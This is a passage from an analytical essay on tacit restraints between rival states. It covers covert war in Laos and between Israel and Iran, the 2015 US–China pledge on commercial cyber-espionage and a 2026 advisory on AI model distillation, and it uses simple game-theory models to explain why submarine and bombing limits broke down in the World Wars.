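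Foreign troops were supposed to leave Laos by 7 October 1962. The United States withdrew its 666 military advisers through the official checkpoints. Only about 40 North Vietnamese left the same way, and American intelligence believed several thousand remained. Hanoi denied having any troops in the country. The CIA then expanded its support for an army of the Hmong, a highland people, using an airline it secretly owned. American aircraft began a bombing campaign in December 1964. Souvanna Phouma, the neutralist prime minister, privately accepted American help and preferred not to have it announced.

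The understanding failed at the start because Moscow could not or would not make Hanoi comply. Poor observability does not explain the failure, since Washington knew that the North Vietnamese had stayed in Laos and Hanoi could hardly miss the bombs. Deniability is not a convincing explanation for North Vietnam's conduct either, because the route through Laos was essential to its war in the South and it would probably have kept using it whatever anyone could prove. Deniability probably mattered more to the United States, because it allowed Washington to fight in Laos without sending an army or announcing that the Geneva settlement had collapsed.

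The pretence had some value. Souvanna's government kept relations with both blocs, the Soviet Union kept its embassy in Vientiane, and neither superpower sent a large ground force. Carson notes in the roundtable that President Johnson paired covert operations in Laos with open ones in Vietnam. The open war showed the American public that he was acting, while the riskier operations in Laos stayed covert.

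But limiting who fights and where does not necessarily limit the amount of violence. The United States dropped about two million tonnes of bombs on Laos by 1973, making it one of the most heavily bombed countries in history. Cormac and Aldrich include Laos among the covert operations whose denials were implausible. Secrecy may also have mattered less to the superpowers by the end. President Nixon publicly acknowledged much of the American role in March 1970, and the Soviet Union did not respond by intervening. South Vietnamese troops openly invaded Laos with American air support the following year, though Congress had barred American ground troops from joining them.

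### Israel and Iran: from silence to open war

For many years, Israel and Iran attacked each other without admitting most of it. Most analysts hold Israel responsible for killing several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020 and for repeatedly sabotaging the enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran supplied weapons to groups that attacked Israel, and each country attacked ships linked to the other. Their main restraint was to avoid openly attacking each other's territory with their own forces.

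Cormac and Aldrich interpret an earlier Israeli operation, the 2007 bombing of a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, as a message to Tehran. Israel did not officially admit the strike for more than a decade. They argue that the strike could deter Iran only if nobody believed the denials. Israel's silence also made it easier for Syria to save face without retaliating, and Syria did not retaliate.

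The pattern had begun to weaken by early 2019, when Israeli leaders spoke openly about their attacks on Iranian forces in Syria. On 1 April 2024, an air strike destroyed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed senior officers of the Revolutionary Guards. Israel did not officially claim the attack, but this time Iran answered openly. On the night of 13 April, it launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first direct attack on Israel from Iranian territory.

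The two governments briefly returned to their old habits. Within a week, a strike damaged an air-defence site near Isfahan. Israel did not claim it, and Iranian officials played it down. This closely fits Carson's theory. He wrote in 2020 that, in recent episodes between the United States and Iran, covert responses seemed to convey a wish to calm things down, while open ones risked a wider conflict.

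The short respite ended on 31 July, when an explosion in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas. Israel did not admit responsibility until December. Iran cited his death among its reasons for firing about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October. Israel answered on 26 October with air strikes that it announced as they took place.

In June 2025 Israel began an open 12-day war against Iran's nuclear programme and armed forces, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had secretly placed weapons inside Iran. On the first day of the war it published video of its agents at work, so Israel could no longer deny even the covert part of the operation. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran again, in a larger campaign that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

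One interpretation is that deniability had postponed this war by giving Israel a less dangerous way to slow Iran's nuclear programme. Israel had been willing to act openly before, bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and announcing it the next day. By 2025 an open attack had become less dangerous for Israel, because it had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and had damaged Iran's air defences. Hamas's attack of October 2023 had also made Israeli leaders more willing to take risks. These changes raised O in the payoffs above.

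The less favourable interpretation is that the covert campaign helped to cause the open one. Iran retaliated in public for attacks that Israel had not claimed, because the victims were too prominent to ignore. A denial allows the injured government to avoid responding but does not oblige it to. Each covert killing also made Iran look weaker if it failed to respond to the next one. Both interpretations are probably partly true, and the wider war that began in 2023 makes it hard to separate them.

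### The disclosure dilemma

A government that detects a rival's violation must decide whether to publicise it. Publicity can embarrass the violator and rally other governments against it. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, identify two ways publicity can also weaken the rule. Governments that learn violations are common expect less disgrace for committing their own, and governments directly threatened by a violation may copy it in self-defence.

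Their model has an enforcer that knows about a violation and another state that does not. A simplified version shows when silence helps. Let N be the value that the uninformed state would lose by weakening the rule, b its own benefit from breaking the rule, and d the extra security it gains by matching a violator. If it thinks there is a probability s that a violation has taken place, it complies when

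N > b + sd.

Suppose N = 5, b = 3 and d = 4. The state complies as long as s is below 0.5. Proof of the violation raises s to 1, and since 3 + 4 is greater than 5, the state then breaks the rule too. The enforcer should therefore keep the violation secret if it cannot make the violator stop and disclosure would provoke others. If pressure would work, or if nobody would follow the violator's example, it should publicise the violation.

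Carnegie and Carson test this on 13 episodes in which states pursued nuclear weapons, and find that the United States concealed what it knew in five of them: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and Iraq before 1990. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a bomb and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that Arab states might seek a Soviet nuclear guarantee, and that other countries would be less willing to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States agreed to keep the secret if Israel neither tested nor declared its weapons.

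The Israeli documents show that officials reasoned this way. The wider comparison is less conclusive, because Washington also had political reasons to protect some of these governments, and Carnegie and Carson accept that several motives could explain its silence about Pakistan. They also count private warnings to other governments as publicity, so some of the eight remaining episodes involved no public accusation.

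In a later article, *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) examine another drawback of publicity. Evidence that convinces outsiders may reveal how an intelligence agency obtained it, and the violator can then block that source. This may be why American officials have not published more about the suspected Chinese nuclear test of 2020. Carnegie and Carson suggest giving the evidence to an international organisation that can keep it secret and still act on it. Tacit restraints rarely have such an organisation, so the injured government usually has to make an accusation without full proof or stay silent.

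Concealing a violation can protect a restraint for a while but weaken confidence in it later. If other governments come to suspect that an enforcer hides violations, the absence of an accusation no longer reassures them. In the simplified model, s then rises even when nobody has cheated.

### Which restraints deniability weakens

Deniability tends to weaken restraints on the act itself, such as a ban on sending troops or killing another state's officials. But it tends to support restraints on escalation, such as limits on where rivals fight and whether they openly attack each other's territory. Korea fits this division best. A clash in Syria in February 2018, in which dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces, also supports it. Cormac and Aldrich report that non-acknowledgement helped to defuse the crisis.

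The evidence that secrecy limits escalation is weaker than Carson's 12 successes out of 16 suggest. Schuessler points out that governments may choose secrecy in wars they can tolerate losing. If so, these wars would probably have stayed limited anyway, and the theory gives little reason to expect restraint in a conflict with higher stakes, such as one over Taiwan. In the same roundtable, the political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that leaders partly create the risk of escalation that secrecy is supposed to manage. A leader who could not act covertly might never have started the risky operation. Carson correctly replies that the risk also depends on what opponents and third parties do, but leaders still create part of it.

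Some governments may deny their actions for reasons that have little to do with their rival. In *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, Duffield (2024) argues that covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences a government depends on for power. On this view, an implausible denial may be aimed mainly at supporters at home, and any restraining effect on the rival is incidental.

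A covert operation can limit escalation only if the rival understands it. British special forces raided Indonesian territory in the 1960s partly to send a warning, but communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the warning had little effect. The problem is worse with cyber espionage, which the victim may discover years later, and with sabotage of an AI project that looks like an equipment failure. A rival that does not know it has been attacked will not retaliate, but it also receives no signal that the attacker intends to stop there.

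Exposure is also becoming more common. Winter-Levy notes that commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators now reveal operations that only intelligence agencies would once have seen. Governments can still refuse to acknowledge these operations, which may leave some room for diplomacy. But if the victim's public can see the evidence, a denial no longer protects the victim's leaders from demands to retaliate, while the attacker may still expect the denial to protect it.

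## The 2015 US–China understanding on commercial cyber-espionage

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping publicly promised that neither of their governments would hack foreign companies to help its own. The promise was unusual because it defined the forbidden act by its purpose. Spies who copied an aircraft maker's designs were breaking the promise if they did it for a rival manufacturer, but could claim to be keeping it if they did it for an air force. Known intrusions by Chinese groups had already fallen sharply before the promise. They stayed low for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

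### What the two governments promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's state visit, neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". This included trade secrets and other confidential business information, but the promise covered only theft committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Commentators usually shorten this to theft "for commercial advantage".

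The understanding did not restrict ordinary state espionage. Chinese hackers had recently stolen some 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US personnel agency, which would not have broken the new rule. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for the US Congress, saw the wording as the first sign that China accepted the American distinction between spying for security and spying for business. Xi had gone further in a speech in Seattle three days earlier, saying that his government would not "encourage or support such attempts by anyone".

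The two sides also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* recounts that they held two rounds of talks by June 2016 and that China reported in August that the hotline was working. Few of the restraints described in earlier sections included a regular way to ask about a suspicious event before making an accusation.

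American pressure had been building since 2013. That February, the security firm Mandiant traced years of corporate theft to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). A national commission put the annual theft of American intellectual property at $300 billion and attributed 50 to 80 per cent of it to China, according to *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), an article in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance then temporarily weakened Washington's position.

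In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with hacking six American organisations in the nuclear, metals and solar industries, the first such American charges against agents of a foreign state. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the Treasury to freeze the assets of people and firms involved in stealing trade secrets. Officials disclosed before Xi's visit that they were preparing sanctions, and Chinese police reportedly arrested a handful of hackers at American request. By mid-October the Treasury had still not sanctioned anyone under the order, so Washington had China's promise and could still threaten sanctions.

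The bargain was lopsided because the United States had long maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it gave up little, as with its later pledge on anti-satellite tests. China's main reason to comply was the threat of sanctions. It had no particular reason to fear that American agencies would start stealing from Chinese firms if it defected. Its restraint therefore differed from that in the repeated game, where each state holds back because the other does.

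China soon made the same promise to other countries. It reached a similar deal with Britain a month later, and the G20 adopted the rule in November 2015. Australia obtained its own commitment in April 2017, Germany has a declaration from Beijing, and the Council on Foreign Relations also lists Canada. None of these governments had prepared sanctions as openly as Washington had.

### What FireEye counted

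The best public data on Chinese hacking in this period came from FireEye, the American security firm that owned Mandiant. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the firm believed were based in China or worked in Chinese interests. FireEye identified 262 compromises by these groups between early 2013 and May 2016, meaning successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries.

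The monthly count was about 60 in February 2013 and peaked at just over 70 that September. It had fallen to about 10 by the beginning of September 2015, before the presidents met, and was below 10 in May 2016. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. It also noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit and suggested that Beijing may have arranged this to avoid embarrassment.

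MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) describes these figures as attacks per month, but FireEye counted the compromises active in each month. An intrusion that lasted a year would therefore appear in twelve monthly totals. If every compromise counted had been new, five months at the early 2013 level would have exceeded the total of 262. The count could fall because hackers broke in less often, or because victims found and removed them sooner.

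FireEye saw mainly its customers' networks. It also counted break-ins to government bodies, which the understanding allowed, and often could not tell what the intruders had taken. Its figures therefore measure Chinese hacking in general more than compliance with the understanding.

Still, the fall was probably real. FireEye sold protection against such attacks and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their decline. Two months after publishing the study, it announced plans to lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity. The heads of the NSA and the CIA also reported fewer Chinese intrusions in 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word.

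Hacking had not stopped, though. From September 2015 to June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their victims included semiconductor firms, an aerospace company and a healthcare organisation. In several cases FireEye saw the hackers collect passwords or install backdoors but did not see them remove any data.

### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began a year before the deal, so the deal cannot have started it. American pressure might have, since prosecutors charged the PLA officers in May 2014, just before the decline began. Daniel McWhorter, a vice president at FireEye, told MIT Technology Review that China could accept the agreement because it "had already changed direction". Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about this pattern, in which a state promises roughly what it was going to do anyway.

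Xi also had domestic reasons to rein in hackers. Some PLA hackers had been working after hours for private gain, using systems they had built for the state, and his anti-corruption campaign treated this as a misuse of public resources. The 2014 indictment alleged that a Chinese state-owned company had hired Unit 61398 to build it a secret database of corporate intelligence. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that China was keeping to the agreement because it was "trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption". He thought the decline did little harm to China as a whole but was a huge loss for individual companies and army units.

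The timing of the fall fits the anti-corruption campaign, which began in early 2013, better than it fits the military reorganisation. China created its Strategic Support Force, which took over the army's cyber units, only in December 2015, when the monthly count had already fallen to about ten. The reorganisation may have kept PLA hackers out of industrial espionage afterwards, but it came too late to explain most of the fall.

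Better concealment is harder to rule out. A firm detects only a share of intrusions. For concealment alone to explain a drop in detected intrusions from 60 to 10, that share would have to fall to a sixth of its former value, for instance from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. If the share only halved, from 60 per cent to 30 per cent, the real number of intrusions would have fallen from 100 to about 33. So hackers could have become much stealthier while also hacking much less.

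Chinese hackers could have hidden their work much better. Members of Unit 61398 had logged in to their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts through the army's hacking network, which helped Mandiant identify them. Greg Austin, a specialist on Chinese cyber policy, thought China was moving from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, in which hackers took everything they could and sorted it later, to more selective theft. That change would reduce commercial theft as well as its visibility, because hackers looking for military technology would no longer take price lists along with the designs.

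Some groups moved to other targets. One that had hacked several American victims through 2014 later turned to Taiwan, India and Japan. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. But FireEye found an overall decline in the 25 other countries as well as in the United States, so most of the drop in intrusions against American targets was not explained by a move to those countries. Russia was not among the 25, so FireEye's count does not measure how much activity moved there.

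The most likely explanation is that American pressure and Xi's own campaign reinforced each other. Beijing already wanted more control over its hackers, and public charges made the freelance ones a diplomatic liability. However, FireEye saw no coordinated change in how the groups worked, and one of them kept hacking chemical companies with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. Either Beijing never ordered a complete halt or some hackers ignored the order.

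### From compliance to accusation

In September 2017 the Justice Department indicted people connected with Boyusec, a nominally private company in Guangzhou that seems to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The alleged victims were the financial firm Moody's Analytics, the German manufacturer Siemens and Trimble, an American maker of satellite-positioning equipment. Prosecutors dated the Trimble theft to the months just after the Obama–Xi meeting.

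The Office of the US Trade Representative concluded in March 2018 that Chinese cyber-espionage against American companies "persists and continues to evolve". An American intelligence report that July also found that China was still stealing from American companies, but "at lower volumes" than before the deal, according to *Chinese theft continues in cyberspace as new threats emerge* (2018).

ASPI and its partners examined the United States, Germany and Australia in September 2018 and judged China to be clearly or probably in breach of its promises to all three. The American part of that judgement is the best supported. For Germany, ASPI cited a survey in which 53 per cent of companies reported cyber-espionage, but the survey covered attackers of every nationality. The Australian evidence included an attack on a university and a case that predated the promise by at least five years. But *Surge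 in China theft of Australia company secrets* quotes an executive at the security firm CrowdStrike as saying there was "no doubt the gloves are off", and cites Australian government sources who reported a surge of thefts in 2018.

In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, was asked whether China was violating the agreement and answered, "We think they are." He said that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015 and that the question was "not black and white", but that China was now well outside the agreed bounds. China's foreign ministry replied that the accusation had no factual basis, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*.

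Not all of the later indictments are evidence of a breach. In October 2018 prosecutors charged ten people over the hacking of American and European aviation companies, but the alleged conspiracy ended in May 2015, four months before the promise. The charges that December against two alleged members of the group APT10 are more relevant, because they covered conduct up to 2018. APT10 had broken into companies that manage computer systems for others, which gave it a route into the networks of potentially thousands of clients.

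*Careful what you wish for*, published in ASPI's *The Strategist* in April 2018, argued that few known intrusions since 2015 clearly broke the terms. It treated Boyusec as an exception, because prosecutors had stressed that the technology stolen from Trimble had no military use, and suggested that some of APT10's operations might be another. Most other cases involved defence firms or dual-use technologies, where China could claim a security purpose.

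ASPI's two articles are less contradictory than they look. China evidently kept stealing from companies, and at least one theft plainly broke its promise. But for most of the thefts, nobody outside the Chinese government could prove that the purpose was commercial.

### Which weakness did the damage

Poor detection contributed to the erosion of the understanding. Responsibility for commercial spying passed from the PLA to units connected with the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding. Segal argues in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* that analysts should measure the harm to the American economy instead of the number of attacks, since a few well-chosen thefts can do more damage than many careless ones. The United States still detected enough to conclude that China was in breach, but it could not show other governments how much theft was continuing.

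American investigators were fairly good at tracing intrusions to China, and sometimes to named people. It was harder to show that the Chinese government had "knowingly" supported them, because the groups that FireEye tracked ranged from soldiers and contractors to patriotic volunteers and criminals. The Strategist suggests that the word "knowingly" may even have encouraged Beijing to use contractors such as Boyusec, whose work it could disclaim. The law firm Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* adds that Washington might withhold its proof to protect intelligence sources. Such secrecy made accusations less convincing to outsiders, though American officials themselves had little doubt.

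The understanding's most distinctive weakness was that it depended on the purpose of a theft, which was often unclear. An investigator can find out which files an intruder copied, but the reason often becomes clear only from what happens to them later, inside a Chinese ministry or company that the investigator cannot see. FireEye said it often found hackers taking data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military, security or economic ends. Even when a theft looked commercial, the beneficiary could be hard to identify. The 2014 indictment implied that stolen solar-industry files had gone to Chinese exporters, but Austin pointed out that about 400 firms fitted the description.

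A simple calculation shows why better detection does not solve this. Suppose an analyst thinks at first that an intrusion is as likely to be commercial as military. The evidence changes the odds according to the rule

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the purpose is commercial ÷ chance of it if the purpose is security).

A government might start by considering a commercial and a military purpose equally likely. If the stolen files are ten times as likely to interest a commercial thief as a military one, as may have been true of the Trimble files, the probability of a commercial purpose rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If they are only 1.2 times as likely to interest a commercial thief, the probability rises to 55 per cent, and a government that retaliated on that basis would be wrong almost half the time.

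In the model of restraint, q is the probability that a rival catches and answers a defection. When the purpose of a theft is ambiguous, q also depends on whether the victim can show that the theft was commercial. Suppose that the United States detects 90 per cent of thefts, attributes 90 per cent of those correctly and would answer half of the ones it could show to be commercial. If it could show a commercial purpose for 90 per cent of the correctly attributed thefts, q would be about 0.36. If it could do so for only 20 per cent, q would be about 0.08, below the 0.11 that restraint required even in the easiest case.

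A government that wants foreign technology can also concentrate on companies whose products have military uses, which gives it much of the commercial benefit while letting it claim a national-security purpose. This is a form of substitution in which the new act looks almost identical to the old one. Schelling's argument about poison gas implied that "no hacking of companies" would have been a more durable rule, because it does not depend on intent. Neither government is likely to have accepted that rule. American agencies had broken into the networks of Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications firm, and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company.

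China may also have understood the distinction between commercial and national-security espionage differently. Its 2015 National Security Law treats economic security as part of national security, and the Communist Party's hold on power depends partly on economic success. A Chinese official could therefore sincerely regard stealing an industrial design as a security operation. If so, some of what Washington called cheating was a disagreement about what the rule meant. The twice-yearly talks might have addressed that disagreement, but more monitoring could not have.

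The last possible explanation is the trade war. In March 2018, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering tariffs based on the trade office's findings (Federal Register, 2018). Cyber theft was the fourth of the practices it listed, so China could not expect to escape the tariffs by giving up hacking alone. In the model, this resembles a very high rate of false alarms. If a state expects the same chance of punishment whether or not it complies, then f equals q, and cheating is the better choice whenever T is greater than R.

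This explains why China would have had little reason to return to compliance after 2018, but the erosion began earlier. The Trimble theft happened while Obama was still president, and Australia, which was not fighting a tariff war with China, reported a surge in the first half of 2018. Lack of pressure may have mattered more in this earlier period. ASPI thought Beijing had concluded that fewer, better-hidden thefts would keep Western frustration tolerable. Segal similarly feared a "new equilibrium" of fewer operations with greater effect.

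Ambiguity about the purpose of the spying explains most of the dispute over whether China was complying, and it made partial defection safer. It does not explain the thefts that had no plausible security purpose, which suggest that Beijing, or the agency concerned, expected to get away with them even if Washington found out. Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, still thought in 2016 that the shift to coordinated, selective spying was worthwhile, because it was less likely to cause escalation than the indiscriminate spying that came before. If he was right, the understanding reduced the risk of escalation even while China was breaking it.

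### Copying AI models in 2026

Neither government is known to have formally withdrawn the 2015 promise, and other countries can still cite the G20 statement as a standard. But the expectation that China will comply and the specific threat that helped produce the promise have both largely disappeared. The newest American accusation, of industrial-scale copying, concerns a practice that hardly anyone had in mind in 2015.

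In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, which means training an AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The companies had allegedly sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and trained their own models on the answers. They allegedly used grey-market intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions and hide where the requests came from, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers.

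The agencies call distillation itself a legitimate technique. They object to its scale, the evasion, and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. They also contend that distillation is the core of the Chinese firms' strategy and makes published training costs misleading, including DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but cannot have used them for the original R1, released in January 2025. Even if this is an error, it does not refute the wider charge.

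It is doubtful that the 2015 promise covers the alleged conduct. The commercial purpose, which was hard to prove in the earlier cases, is fairly clear here because the accused companies sell AI services and want better products. The other parts of the definition are harder to meet. The promise binds governments, and the agencies say only that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of saying that the government conducted or supported the practice.

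It is also unclear whether distillation is theft of intellectual property. A hacker who copies a model's parameters takes a secret, whereas a distiller collects answers that the service gives its users and breaches a contract that forbids using them to build a competitor. The charge of theft is stronger where companies extracted a model's step-by-step reasoning, which developers often hide to prevent imitation. Fake accounts and disguised locations strengthen it further, but they do not make every answer a trade secret.

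A less familiar passage from the 2015 visit fits better. USITO's *State Visit Outcomes Include US-China Cyber Space Cooperation* quotes an affirmation that "states and companies should not by illegal methods" exploit technology for commercial gain. This applies to companies directly and does not require hacking. But it covers only illegal methods, and breaking a website's terms of use is not necessarily illegal. The United States could reasonably invoke this passage against the fraudulent access, but would have more trouble invoking it against distillation itself, which American developers also practise.

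The agencies' advice to AI companies relies little on Chinese restraint. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns of use, sharing information about them, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the copied data is worth less. Altered answers reduce the gain from defection (T in the model), so they can work even if nobody punishes the culprit. However, a legitimate customer who sends many requests may be mistaken for a distiller and receive worse answers without being told.

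## How new weapons change the payoffs of restraint

A new weapon can break down a restraint even when rivals observe each other well, if it changes what they gain or lose by keeping to it. Obeying a rule can become dangerous, as it did for submarines that had to surface before sinking a merchant ship. A weapon may be so inaccurate that nobody can tell whether its user meant to break the rule, as with night bombers in 1940. A new weapon can also make a rule easier to break, as some writers argue armed drones have done for the rule against assassination.

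Each of these changes a different quantity in the repeated game. Suppose that keeping the rule costs a state c in every round. Its payoff from mutual restraint is then R − c, and the required chance that a rival catches and answers a defection becomes

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R + c) / (δ(R − c − P)).

A higher c makes defection more tempting and also leaves the state with less to lose if restraint ends. With the earlier values (R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and δ = 0.9), q must be at least 0.11 when c is 0 and at least 0.33 when c is 1. When c is above 1.6, no monitoring is good enough to sustain restraint. The table compares this with the other two changes.

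| Effect of the weapon | Change in the model | Required q |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.11 |
| Obeying the rule becomes costly | R falls from 3 to 2 | 0.33 |
| Accidents look like violations | False-alarm rate f rises from 0 to 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Breaking the rule becomes cheaper | T rises from 5 to 9 | 0.33 |

A small cost of compliance can therefore do as much damage as a much larger rise in temptation.

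### Submarines and the danger of obeying

Before the First World War, the customary law of naval warfare required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and to put the people aboard in safety before sinking it. A cruiser could do this easily enough, but a submarine had no room for prisoners and had to surface to make the search. On the surface it lost its main protection, concealment, and a single shell could leave it unable to dive.

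Early in the First World War, when most merchant ships had no guns, German submarines often followed the rule that they must warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Britain then armed many of its merchant ships and told captains to ram submarines if they could. It also sent out Q-ships, decoys that looked like harmless freighters until a submarine surfaced nearby and the crew uncovered hidden guns. A submarine captain who gave a warning now risked losing his boat.

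In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone. That May a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. Protests from Washington twice led Germany to restrict its attacks, but on 1 February 1917 Germany dropped the restrictions, gambling that it could starve Britain before American help arrived. The United States declared war in April.

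Fear of American intervention had restrained Germany more than fear of British submarines had. The Royal Navy had already driven German merchant ships off the oceans, so Britain had few targets left for retaliation in kind.

The naval powers revived the rule after the war, wrote it into the London treaty of 1930 and reaffirmed it in a protocol of 1936, which Germany also accepted. The protocol was binding law, but it had no inspectors or set penalties, so it depended on reciprocity much as a tacit restraint does. When the next war began, Hitler gave strict orders to obey it. Legro (1994) explains in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that Hitler hoped to avoid fighting Britain and America and remembered what unrestricted attacks had cost Germany in the last war.

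The first breach came on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, when the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain later said he had mistaken the ship for an armed cruiser. Britain assumed the attack was deliberate and took defensive measures in response, some of which, in Legro's view, broke at least the spirit of the protocol. British merchant ships carried guns and reported submarines by radio, and on 1 October the Admiralty announced that it had told them to ram submarines. The radio reports mattered as much as the guns, because even an unarmed ship could now summon aircraft.

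German submariners cited the British measures when they asked their superiors to lift the restrictions. By October 1939 Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, and Britain did the same to German ships from the spring of 1940.

The United States abandoned restraint without such a spiral. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan. No American submarine had yet tried to stop a Japanese freighter, so the order must have rested on expected dangers and gains. The gains were large, because Japan imported most of its oil and many other raw materials by sea. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

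After the Second World War, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, told the Nuremberg tribunal that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Partly for that reason, the tribunal did not base its sentence for Karl Dönitz, the commander of Germany's submarines, on his breaches of the rules of submarine warfare.

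The danger of surfacing explains why navies found the rule hard to keep, but it doesn't fully explain when they broke it. Legro accepts that the rule made German submarines more vulnerable, but adds that Germany had only 26 ocean-going submarines in September 1939 and could normally keep about a third of them on station, while Dönitz thought he needed 300. An immediate unrestricted campaign would therefore have achieved little. The temptation to break the rule grew as the fleet did, and Germany had less to lose diplomatically by breaking it once it was also at war with the United States.

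### Bombing and the problem of intent

At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany publicly agreed to spare civilians and undefended towns, although no treaty specifically limited the bombing of cities. German aircraft bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam in May 1940. Historians still argue over whether those cities counted as defended, which would have made them permitted targets. Britain and Germany did show restraint toward each other for a time. Douglas (1948), a wartime head of Britain's fighter force, reports in his official dispatch, *Air Operations by Fighter Command*, that German night bombers undertook only minor operations in the first ten months of the war.

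An air force can keep to such a limit only if its crews can find their targets. British crews could do so by day, but daylight also exposed them to German fighters. In December 1939 Britain lost about half of a force of 22 Wellingtons in one daylight operation against German warships. The Royal Air Force (RAF) moved most of its long-range bombing to the night, which protected the crews but hid the ground from them.

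A British civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, assessed the accuracy of British bombing in August 1941 by comparing 633 target photographs with what the crews had claimed. Of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target in June and July, only one in three had come within five miles of it. According to Military Wiki's *Butt Report*, the proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole, and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 79 square miles, so German officials would often have been unable to tell from the craters whether the crews had aimed at a factory or at the houses around it.

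New equipment helped less than the RAF had hoped. Gee, a radio navigation aid introduced in 1942, could place an aircraft only within a diamond-shaped area three to four miles long. When 69 aircraft bombed Cologne that April using Gee alone, some bombs landed ten miles away, according to a Canadian official history.

Even rare accidents become likely when raids are frequent. If each raid has a 1 per cent chance of producing an accident that looks deliberate, the chance of at least one such accident in n raids is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10 per cent after ten raids and 63 per cent after a hundred.

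The decisive accident came on the night of 24 August 1940, when twelve German bombers overshot their targets, aircraft factories and oil refineries about 20 miles east of London, and hit the capital, which Hitler had forbidden them to bomb. The damage was light and four people died. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 British bombers set out for Berlin. After further British raids, Hitler declared on 4 September that Germany would wipe out Britain's cities. On 7 September some 350 German bombers attacked London, beginning the Blitz, a campaign of night raids that lasted until the following May.

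Legro gives reasons to doubt that Churchill mistook the raid for the start of a campaign against London. Only twelve aircraft took part. British intelligence may have known of Hitler's order, though the evidence is one uncorroborated interview. Churchill had also asked in July about being able to bomb Berlin, and had given 1 September as a planning date.

Another theory is that Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from the RAF's hard-pressed fighter bases. Legro finds little direct evidence for this, and notes that the fighter force was in less trouble on 24 August than two weeks later. Either way, inaccurate bombing gave Churchill a justification he could use whether or not he believed it. A government that already wants to test a weapon can use ambiguous signals from a test site in much the same way.

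Britain had broken the limit first. Its bombers hit Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, perhaps without authority, and the Cabinet approved attacks on German industry four days later. Germany had warned that its restraint depended on Britain's, yet it did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly supposed that someone on the British side had panicked during the battle for France. Such ambiguity can lead a rival to overlook a violation as easily as to exaggerate it.

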